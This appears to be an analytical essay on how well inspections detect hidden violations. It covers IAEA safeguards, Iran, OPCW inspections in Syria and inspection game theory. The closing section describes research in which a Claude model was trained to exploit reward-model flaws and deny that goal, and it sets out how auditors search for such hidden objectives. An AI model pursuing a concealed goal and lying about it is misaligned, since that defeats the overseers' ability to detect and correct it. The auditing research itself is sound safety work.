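Inspectors can calculate the probability of detecting plutonium missing from a state's accounts, but not the probability of finding a hidden plant. A small centrifuge plant can fit into an ordinary industrial building and uses little electricity, so whether inspectors find it depends on procurement records, defectors, satellite images and luck. The IAEA sets performance targets for how hard its staff should look, but these targets do not measure how often the staff would succeed.

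Around 2013, Russia and several other states objected that analysing a state as a whole to reach the broader conclusion gave IAEA staff too much discretion and could let other governments' intelligence influence the result. Other critics think the conclusion is too strong, because even under the Additional Protocol inspectors can visit only a tiny part of a country and need some clue about where to go.

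The IAEA replies that it applies the same standards to every state, that several levels of management and a committee review each plan, and that its procedure gives "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results". This is a fair answer to the complaint about discretion, but not to the one about hidden sites, because two teams that follow the same procedure with the same information will tend to agree with each other and miss the same sites.

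The agency's record is of limited help in judging how well it searches. Nobody has publicly shown that a state with the broader conclusion was hiding a weapons programme at the time, but most of these states probably do not want one. If each of the 75 had a 1% chance of hiding a programme, there would be a 47% chance that none of them had one, and in that case the record would be clean however poor the search was. The record would also be clean if a state had hidden a programme and nobody had found it.

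A mistaken conclusion could also make later detection less likely. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* explains that the broader conclusion allows the IAEA to streamline its checks in the United Arab Emirates. This is sensible if the conclusion is right. The IAEA reconsiders the conclusion every year, so its staff could correct a mistake, but they would have evidence from fewer visits.

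### Iran: traces of old work

Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it. In 2018 Israel's prime minister claimed that a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, had held secret nuclear material. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, although Iran had apparently cleared the site. In 2020, after months of refusals, Iran let them sample two more places, where they also found uranium particles. Iran has suggested that saboteurs could have left such traces.

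The IAEA's May 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, found that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at three places. The agency assessed that they were part of a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the report contained no evidence of a continuing illicit programme. Sampling exposed Iran's past work more than 15 years after most of it had ended.

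### Iran: inspections after the strikes

In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025).

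Iran then held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). At 60%, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections there after the Board passed a critical resolution in November 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes. In its statement for 2025, the IAEA therefore drew no conclusion about the material at the damaged facilities. At the undamaged ones, it saw no sign of diversion and concluded that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

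In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Security Council action unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any resolution. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", while the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented access.

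*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before November the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency still did not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan was or whether the plant contained nuclear material. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a December newsletter article from Savage Minds, describes the same deadlock. Iran also argues that inspections during a war could provide intelligence for further attacks.

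A state that had diverted the uranium would refuse access, but so might a state that had left it under the rubble and feared another strike. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but it also prevents inspectors from ruling diversion out.

Some other information still reaches the agency. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. This is useful evidence about the facilities but much weaker evidence about the uranium, which Iran could have moved in a few vehicles.

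Access alone would not settle the matter either, because for about 18 months the IAEA has lacked what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and records that links one measurement to the next. Inspectors would have to measure the stock again and compare it with the estimate from June 2025. If they found less, they would need to work out how much the bombing had buried or scattered before they could say whether any was missing.

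## Chemical weapons inspection and Syria's incomplete declaration

The reactors, raw materials and skills used to make chemical weapons also produce pesticides, inks and medicines, so inspectors seldom find evidence as clear as highly enriched uranium in a sample, which shows that somebody enriched it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned making, keeping and using chemical weapons since 1997. It has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that member states comply. A state that joins must declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has, and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. It must also declare much of its civilian chemical industry every year.

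### Which plants the OPCW inspects

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds only as much as that purpose needs. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for making bombs. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so routine checks rely on amounts, equipment and three lists of chemicals, called schedules.

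| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Inspections in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | About 100 grams | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 42 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 19 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides, plastics ingredients and solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 169 |

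The total of 241 was typical of the years before the pandemic disrupted travel. Inspectors give plants in the last two rows five days' notice and normally stay for 24 hours.

A computer chooses those plants partly at random, but also considers what is known about each site and spreads the inspections across regions. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. In a country with 1,000 eligible sites, a given site therefore has at most a 2% chance of a visit in any year, and about 18% over ten years. If inspectors would recognise a violation during half of their visits, the detection probability d over ten years is below 10%.

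### Why ordinary chemistry makes absence hard to show

Under the Convention's rules, inspectors at these plants verify in particular "the absence of any Schedule 1 chemical". Many plants make small batches of different products in the same equipment and wash it between batches. A plant that makes phosphorus-based pesticides has much of what it would need to make a nerve agent, so its equipment is weak evidence either way. A clean reactor may mean that nobody misused it or that somebody washed it after misusing it.

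The thresholds also exclude small plants. A few tonnes of nerve agent could kill a great many people, but 200 tonnes is a modest yearly output for a commercial plant. Anyone who builds a secret plant will not declare it, so the computer cannot select it for inspection.

A search for chemical traces has a higher d and fewer false alarms for sarin than for mustard gas. Sarin breaks down into a compound that has hardly any other source and can stay in soil for a long time. Mustard gas breaks down into thiodiglycol, which an ink factory may have bought in bulk.

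Inspectors may also be looking for the wrong chemicals. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. Using them as weapons was already illegal, but inspectors' instruments usually run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. This protects the plant's trade secrets but also hides any agent missing from the library. Britain claims in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was very likely killed with epibatidine, a toxin on none of the three schedules.

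### Challenge inspections

A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in the other state, declared or not.

1. The state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 states. It names the site and explains which breach it suspects.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, for which three-quarters of its members (31) must vote. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the host has no right to refuse.
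3. The OPCW notifies the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. The host and the inspectors negotiate a boundary around the site. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave. Inspectors may check these, but not people or private cars.
5. The host must let the inspectors inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival.
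6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.
7. They deliver a final report within 30 days of finishing. The Council then considers whether there was a breach, and also whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, negotiating with the host over what they may see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to inspect. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. Whenever it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector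 look in from the doorway.

If inspectors may enter 5 of 20 buildings and one contains a weapon, they have a 25% chance of picking it, provided that they choose the buildings and the host cannot predict which ones. A host can also have five days between the notice and the first entry, which reduces d further. That is enough time to scrub a small laboratory, though removing heavy equipment past the exit checks would be much harder.

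No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has for years published findings that several members are in breach.

I think the most likely explanation is that finding nothing would hurt the accuser. Suppose an accuser is 80% sure of a violation and d, the chance that inspectors detect a real violation, is 30%. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still be 74% sure, but the accused state will announce that international inspectors have cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence sources to justify its request, and the accused state can demand an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites in return.

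Others point out that states have had gentler options than a challenge inspection. They can ask each other for clarification, and after the Salisbury attack Britain invited the OPCW to take samples there. The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some states from cheating. The record cannot settle this, since it would look the same whether the threat worked well or nobody believed in it. Each year without a request probably makes any future request look more hostile.

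### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The OPCW knows much more about d in its laboratories than in its inspections. It lets outside laboratories analyse its samples only after they have earned designation through proficiency tests.

The organisers add traces of relevant chemicals, such as the breakdown products of a nerve agent, to soil, water or another material, often with harmless substances that make the analysis harder. The laboratories don't know what the organisers added. They have 15 days to report what they found and must confirm each chemical by at least two different techniques. To be designated, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in three consecutive tests, and it earns an A only if it identifies every chemical. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails the test. If a designated laboratory's results fall below the standard, the OPCW suspends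 or withdraws its designation.

This resembles Mills's seeded faults in software, but its assumption is safer because a planted trace of a sarin product is the same molecule as a real one. The standard is also demanding, since a laboratory with a 90% chance of finding each of five chemicals in a test would find all five only 59% of the time.

The OPCW's own laboratory splits each real sample and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it knows. Agreement between the laboratories is good evidence against a laboratory error. But they all test the same sample, so they will all miss a weapon if the inspectors took that sample from the wrong drain. Proficiency tests cannot measure the risk of sampling in the wrong place.

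### Syria declares its stock

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Syria joined the Convention three weeks later to avoid threatened air strikes (AP, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Ships removed the last of them in June 2014, and most of the dangerous ones were neutralised aboard an American vessel at sea.

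The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all declared chemicals removed from Syria and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. It also states that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to ask Syria about gaps in its chemical weapons declaration. Samples from a military research site contained traces of chemicals linked to sarin and VX that the declaration did not explain, and Syria could not properly document what had become of about 2,000 bombs designed for chemical agents. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. By 2022 the team had opened 24 issues and closed 4. By May 2026 it had opened 26 and closed 7, and the OPCW said the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents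 and munitions.

### Sarin after the declared stock had gone

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. In October, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, and in 2018 the OPCW's members created an Investigation and Identification Team to name the perpetrators in cases the joint investigation had not covered.

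| Attack | Agent | Whom the team identified |
|---|---|---|
| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The team's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. The sarin attacks are much stronger evidence than the chlorine attacks that Syria's declaration was incomplete, because chlorine is widely sold, while Syria had declared that it no longer had any sarin or the means to make it.

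Chemical analysis strengthened the link to the Syrian state. The OPCW had kept samples of a sarin ingredient from Syria's stock during the removal in 2014. Investigators compared the impurities in these samples with residues from the 2017 attacks and found the same unusual markers. Syria had therefore either kept some of the old ingredient or made more by the same method. The stored samples helped answer a question that arose later, as the malware in security firms' archives did.

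Syria denied using chemical weapons, and Russia has rejected the findings. Two former OPCW inspectors also publicly disputed the evidence on Douma, but an internal inquiry concluded that they had not seen all of it. Their dispute concerned a chlorine attack, so even if they were right, their objections would not weaken the case for undeclared sarin.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the member states took away its voting rights. *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*, in The Times of Israel, calls this step unprecedented.

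### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. On his first visit to Damascus, the OPCW's director-general spoke of "eleven years of obstruction by the previous authorities" (Global Issues, *Syria*, 2025).

Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now believes that more than 100 others may have played a part in the weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these and taken 19 samples. They concluded that Syria perhaps should have declared at least four of the locations. Deteriorated, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

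Evidence can also disappear during a search. Somebody removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) began to reassess the full extent of the programme, but had to withdraw its staff from the country that month because of fighting in the region.

The largest discovery came in May, when a team visited several high-priority places in northern and central Syria. The OPCW reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those that fell on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those that struck Ghouta in 2013. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026), which quotes Reuters, adds that the finds included sarin ingredients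 and hexamine, one of the chemical markers of the sarin used in earlier attacks.

In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, the munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. ThePrint explains that these were "category three" weapons, meaning unfilled ones. That is 12 fewer than the 54 bombs counted in May, perhaps because investigators want to keep some as evidence for trials.

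In early November, inspectors identified what they believe to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The OPCW's 158th monthly report followed on 24 November. CBW Events, a catalogue of documents on chemical and biological weapons, lists the report under a new title, which refers to the elimination of "any Remnants of the Assad-Era Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme".

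The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador to the United Nations said in September that the OPCW was looking for "so-called concealed elements" in order to accuse the former government. The new government has a motive to expose its predecessor, but it also has a motive to declare the matter closed, and it regained its voting rights in July although 19 issues had still been open in May. OPCW inspectors examined the munitions, so the physical evidence does not depend on the government's word alone.

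Most of the suspected places remain unvisited. Four of the roughly 20 visited so far were declarable, and the same rate would suggest about 16 more among the remaining 80. Inspectors presumably went to the most promising places first, so the real number among those 80 may be lower. But the list contains only places that somebody already suspects, so it may miss others.

### "All declared weapons destroyed"

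By 2016 the OPCW could truthfully say that all the chemical weapons Syria had declared were gone. Inspectors had checked the declared chemicals as they left the country and followed them to their destruction, so d was high for any cheating on that part. But the accounts were based on Syria's own list, so they would still have balanced if Syria had held back 13 tonnes, 1% of the declared amount.

Politicians often left out the word "declared". John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said in July 2014 that the agreement had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out". In January 2017, about ten weeks before the sarin attacks on Ltamenah began, President Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, said that Syria had verifiably given up its stockpile.

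The OPCW itself kept the two claims separate, reporting every month that the declared chemicals were gone and that the declaration was incomplete. The IAEA similarly limits its conclusion for some states to declared material. But the destruction of 1,300 tonnes was a clear event that made headlines, unlike the list of unanswered questions about paperwork.

The gaps in Syria's declaration were weaker evidence of hidden weapons than they may now appear. Iraq also had bombs it could not account for, and it turned out to have no stockpile. Syria differed from Iraq because there was new physical evidence, first unexplained traces at its research site and then sarin in the bodies of people killed three years after the declared chemicals had left. Before April 2017, an observer who took every gap as a hidden weapon would have been closer to the truth, but would have been using the same reasoning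 that failed in Iraq.

Defenders of the 2013 agreement can fairly say that air strikes would probably not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and that Syria could no longer use what inspectors had destroyed. The agreement also gave the OPCW the reference samples that later linked the sarin to the Syrian state.

The same distinction applies outside Syria. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stock, which was also the last of the chemical weapons that Convention members had declared. In a November 2026 statement, Britain praised the Convention for ridding the world of "entire declared stockpiles" and then accused Russia of the Salisbury attack in March 2018. The attack used Novichok, which was not in Russia's declaration, and came less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of everything Russia had declared. Russia denies the accusation.

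## How likely detection must be to deter a violation

Syria promised in 2013 to give up all its chemical weapons but kept some. Whoever decided this presumably judged that inspectors would not find them, or that the consequences would be bearable. Inspectors try to influence such judgements as well as to find what is hidden. Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements usually called INFCIRC/153, sets two aims: the timely detection of diverted nuclear material and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

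Deterrence does not need certainty. Many drivers keep to the speed limit although the police catch few of the people who break it.

Governments have disagreed about how much deterrence matters. The IAEA (1985) wrote that it was relevant in "very few cases, if any", because states accept safeguards voluntarily, not to deter themselves. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, observed that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted nuclear material. Deterrence and assurance can require very different amounts of inspection.

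### Checking a random sample

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg, one significant quantity, could empty four cans and refill them with something else. An inspector checks 52 cans at random, which leaves 48 unchecked. She misses the diversion only if all four emptied cans are among those 48. The first emptied can has a 48/100 chance of being unchecked, the second has a 47/99 chance if she has missed the first, and so on.

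probability of missing all four = (48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 5%

The detection probability d is therefore 95%. If she checked 51 cans, she would miss the diversion 5.4% of the time, so 52 is the smallest sample that reaches 95%. A bigger store needs a bigger sample because the state still has to empty only four cans. For 1,000 cans, the inspector would have to check 527.

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses cans at random. If she always checks the 52 nearest the door, an operator who has noticed this will take the plutonium from the back, and d will be zero. The calculation also assumes that each check is reliable. If a check detects an emptied can only half the time, d falls to 70%. The state could also take 80 grams from every can. Every can in the sample would then be short by only 4%, which a crude instrument would not detect.

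### The threshold for deterrence

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may break the rules. In the simplest version, a violator gains g if nobody detects the violation and loses c if the inspector does, compared with obeying the rules. Its expected result is

(1 − d) × g − d × c

This is negative, so the violator does better by complying, when

d > g / (g + c)

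If g = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so nobody has to measure either in money or any other unit. The ratio affects how much work the inspector has to do, as the example of the store of 100 cans illustrates.

| Cans checked | Detection probability | Smallest loss that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 7.6 |
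| 16 | 51% | 0.97 |
| 44 | 91% | 0.10 |
| 52 | 95% | 0.05 |

An inspector who checks three cans should deter a violator who would lose nine times as much if caught as it could gain. But finding nothing wrong with those cans is weak evidence, and if the probability of a diversion was 10% beforehand, it is still 8.9% afterwards. Deterrence lowers the prior probability p, because a state that expects to lose by cheating is less likely to cheat. An outsider who trusts the deterrent can therefore be fairly confident after a weak search that nothing was diverted, but her confidence depends on an assumption about how the state reasons.

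The IAEA did not derive its target, a d of 90% to 95%, from such a threshold, and it acknowledged that its detection goals involve policy judgements and do not follow from physical or technical axioms (IAEA, 1983). A plant that misses the target may still deter cheating. In *Proliferation Risk Assessment for Large Reprocessing Facilities with Simulation and Modeling*, Suzuki and Demuth (2011) estimated that accounting at a hypothetical plant of Rokkasho's size would detect a loss of 8 kg over 30 days with a probability of about 74%. Adding a process-monitoring system with a 65% chance of detecting the loss raised their estimate to 91%, assuming that the two systems fail independently. Even without the second system, a violator would be deterred if its loss when caught exceeded about a third of its gain when not caught.

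But nobody knows g and c for a real government. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) states that in many applications people can estimate them only very roughly or not at all. They also differ between states, so the same d may deter one state and not another. Some IAEA administrators nevertheless wanted to set inspection effort by detection probability alone. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

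### Random visits under a public rule

Avenhaus and Krieger think the first inspection game in the open literature was probably one that Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, published in 1962 with a nuclear test ban in mind. In his game, the inspector can make a limited number of visits over several periods, and the violator sees each visit as it happens.

In the simplest case, the inspector has one visit to use in two periods. If she always visits in the same period, the violator cheats in the other. Choosing the period at random helps, but if she visits in the first, the violator knows it can cheat safely in the second. With a gain of g = 1 and a penalty of c = 9, her best plan is to visit in the first period with probability 1/11. A violator who cheats at once then expects 10/11 − 9/11 = 1/11. One who waits, and cheats only if the visit has already happened, also expects 1/11. A larger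 penalty reduces this expected gain but never to zero.

An inspector does better by deciding at random, separately for each period, whether to visit. If each period has an 11% chance of a visit, and a visit always exposes a violation, cheating has an expected value of 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10 in either period. She averages only 0.22 visits over the two periods, and deters the violator because a visit in the first does not make the second safe. But her budget must allow for occasional visits in both periods.

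Keeping the probability of a visit secret would not help the inspector. If visits cost her money and each side chooses without knowing what the other will do, the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. If the operator were sure to comply, the inspector would save the money by not visiting, but the operator would then cheat and she would start visiting again. In the stable outcome, she visits just often enough to make the operator indifferent between complying and cheating, and the operator sometimes cheats.

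In the 1960s the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by publicly committing to a rule, an approach game theorists call inspector leadership. If she announces an 11% chance of a visit and the operator believes her, it complies every time. Paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153 allows a similar arrangement. The IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling, but should tell the state about the general programme from time to time, so the operator knows the rule but not the dates.

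The inspected party has to believe that inspections will continue. If the threat of inspection deters violations, inspectors will find nothing year after year, and their funders may conclude that the inspections can stop. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore treat the number of inspections as fixed by international agreement, so that the inspector cannot reduce it to save money.

By the 1990s, deterrence had become an explicit goal of the theory. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) look for an inspection scheme that ideally makes the other party obey the rules. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) adds that if deterrence fails, the inspector wants to detect the violation with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

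One of Avenhaus and Krieger's models covers both deterrence and speed of detection. An inspector can make one surprise visit a year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and a full check at the end of the year catches anything she missed. The violator gains a fixed amount for each quarter the violation goes undetected and incurs a penalty once it is detected. The violator has to plan ahead, without seeing whether the inspector has come.

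The inspector's best plan is to visit at the end of the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. Whether the violator starts at the beginning of the year or right after the first or second possible visit, it expects to go undetected for 11/6 quarters, or about 1.83. It is deterred if the penalty is more than 1.83 times its gain per quarter. If she always came in the middle of the year, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain per quarter. Randomising therefore helps only a little in this example, but the probabilities do not depend on the payoffs, which she can hardly estimate.

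### When the threshold is wrong

The formula assumes that the violator compares expected gains and losses. That assumption doesn't apply to a programming mistake such as Heartbleed, and whether it applies to an AI developer or a model is a separate question. It may also fail for a government. A leader who thinks his country will not survive without a bomb may value having one nine times as much as avoiding any penalty, and the probability of detection needed to deter him is then 90%. He may also expect other people to suffer the penalty.

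Deterrence also depends on how often punishment follows detection. Suppose only one in five violators caught by inspectors is punished, and the rest keep their gain. With g = 1 and c = 9, d must then exceed 50% instead of 10%. If punishment follows less than one time in ten, even certain detection does not deter.

The IAEA warned in 1983 that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that did not expect effective sanctions. The agency itself can suspend assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment it supplied, and suspend a state's membership rights. Heavier penalties depend on other governments, which are reluctant to specify them in advance. This makes it hard to announce the penalty c as credibly as a sampling rule.

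There are also many ways to delay a finding. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, points out that even "diversion" is not a term of art, and that people dispute what the provisions on non-compliance mean. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can report a state without proof of diversion if inspectors are unable to verify that there has been none. But the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Lyman argues that the agency has been so reluctant to treat unexplained discrepancies as violations that some stayed unresolved for years or even decades.

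A late response may also be weaker. If a state can make its bomb parts before the IAEA reports the violation, as Cochran fears, other governments will have to decide how to punish a state that might already have a nuclear weapon.

False alarms weaken deterrence because punishing honest operators makes compliance less attractive. If 5% of honest operators suffered the full penalty, the threshold in the example would rise from 10% to 14.5%. The effect is much greater when the detection probability d is barely above the false alarm probability f. For a loss of 8 kg, the annual account at Rokkasho has a detection probability of about 6.2% and a false alarm probability of 5%. If every alarm led to punishment, cheating would add only 1.2 percentage points to the risk of punishment, and the penalty would have to be nearly 80 times the gain to deter it.

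Inspectors avoid this by investigating before they accuse anyone. The IAEA explained in 1985 that most anomalies have innocent causes, such as recording errors, and that following them up reduces the final false alarm probability far below 5%. But follow-up can take years, as it did at the Tokai fuel plant. If violators can expect the same delay, they have time to hide the evidence or finish the work.

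Deterrence depends on what the would-be violator believes d, the probability of detection, to be. A state that believes d is 5% will not be deterred even if the true value is 50%, while a state that believes it is 50% may be deterred by a camera that no longer works. The IAEA accepted that it could not know how a state perceives the risk. Operators often have good information, because they know their plants and can see how often inspectors come. According to Cochran, limited money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the IAEA's own goals called for. Publishing the true d helps an inspector only if it is above the threshold for deterrence. If it is below, a would-be violator learns that cheating is worth the risk.

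### Have safeguards deterred anyone?

In 1983 the IAEA could report that it had not found a single diversion in twenty years. It also described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations. Iraq was starting its secret enrichment work at about that time, mostly where inspectors did not look.

The clean record of 1983 is weak evidence that safeguards deter, as is the IAEA's later record with the broader conclusion, because few states may have wanted to cheat. If safeguards deterred nobody and each of the treaty's 39 non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities had a 2% chance of diverting material, there would still be a 45% chance that none did. If effective deterrence would have made a clean record certain, somebody who was 50% sure that safeguards deter should be only 69% sure after seeing the record. If inspectors would have caught just half of the diversions, she should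 be 60% sure.

Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all relied mainly on material or plants that they had not declared, as one would expect if inspections made the declared sites unattractive. The IAEA had said that the risk of detection should be high enough to make a determined state prefer another path, such as openly leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea took that path after its declaration had failed the IAEA's checks. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and reprocessed fuel rods that had been under IAEA seal. Safeguards may well have deterred these countries from secretly diverting declared material, but they did not deter them from trying to get a bomb.

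Another explanation is that the declared plants were not much use for making weapons, so these states would have built secret ones anyway. Iraq provides a partial test because it had highly enriched uranium in its declared research reactor fuel, which inspectors checked regularly. It left this fuel alone for years, but after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it started a crash programme to extract the uranium for a bomb. Iraq admitted this in 1995. The war stopped the work before it had recovered any uranium. This fits the inspection game fairly well, because once Iraq faced a war, being caught by the IAEA could add little to its losses, and a bomb would have been worth more. It is only one case, though, and the Iraqi government's motives are partly guesswork.

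Better inspection methods may have strengthened the deterrent. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's view that environmental sampling has become a significant deterrent to secretly making highly enriched uranium in a declared plant. His view is plausible, but it is a judgement about what operators would otherwise have done. South Korea disclosed its laser enrichment after its Additional Protocol took effect, which also suggests that governments respond when d increases, although the work was already over.

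A good test would compare states that differ only in how closely inspectors watch them. The Additional Protocol does not provide that comparison, because states choose whether to adopt it, and a state that plans to cheat has a reason to refuse.

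## How well audits find goals planted in AI models

Researchers can test AI audits by training a goal into one copy of a model, leaving another copy alone, and asking auditors who do not know the goal to look for it. Nobody can test weapons inspections this way, because that would mean giving one of two identical states a secret weapons programme. As with seeded faults in software, the share of planted goals that the auditors find estimates the detection probability d. Researchers can also use the untouched copies to estimate the false alarm probability f.

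### The auditors' tools

Some tools work on a model's activations. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on activations from two kinds of example, such as honest and dishonest answers, so that it can sort new ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks the activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for something a person can name, such as criticism of government. Activation steering changes the activations while the model answers. An auditor might add the pattern that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones and see whether the answers change.

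Other tools need no access to the internals. The simplest is an interview, where the auditor asks the model about its goals or gives it tasks that might expose them. She can also write the first few words of the model's answer herself, let the model write the user's side of the conversation, or have it continue a plain piece of text. These variations sometimes reveal training material that the model omits from its ordinary answers. If the developer hands over the training data, the auditor can also search it for documents or conversations that could have taught the model an unwanted goal.

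### Four teams and one planted goal

The best-known test with human auditors is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train a chatbot to get higher scores from a reward model, a program that grades its answers. Reward models sometimes give bad answers high scores. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to give whatever answers reward models score highly, even when these do not help the user, and to deny having this goal.

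Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only send it messages. Between them, the three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, interviews and searches of the training data.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about d. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise tested only one goal. The training data included documents about the flaws of reward models, which gave the teams something to find, and a goal that arose by accident might not come from any such documents.

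### AuditBench

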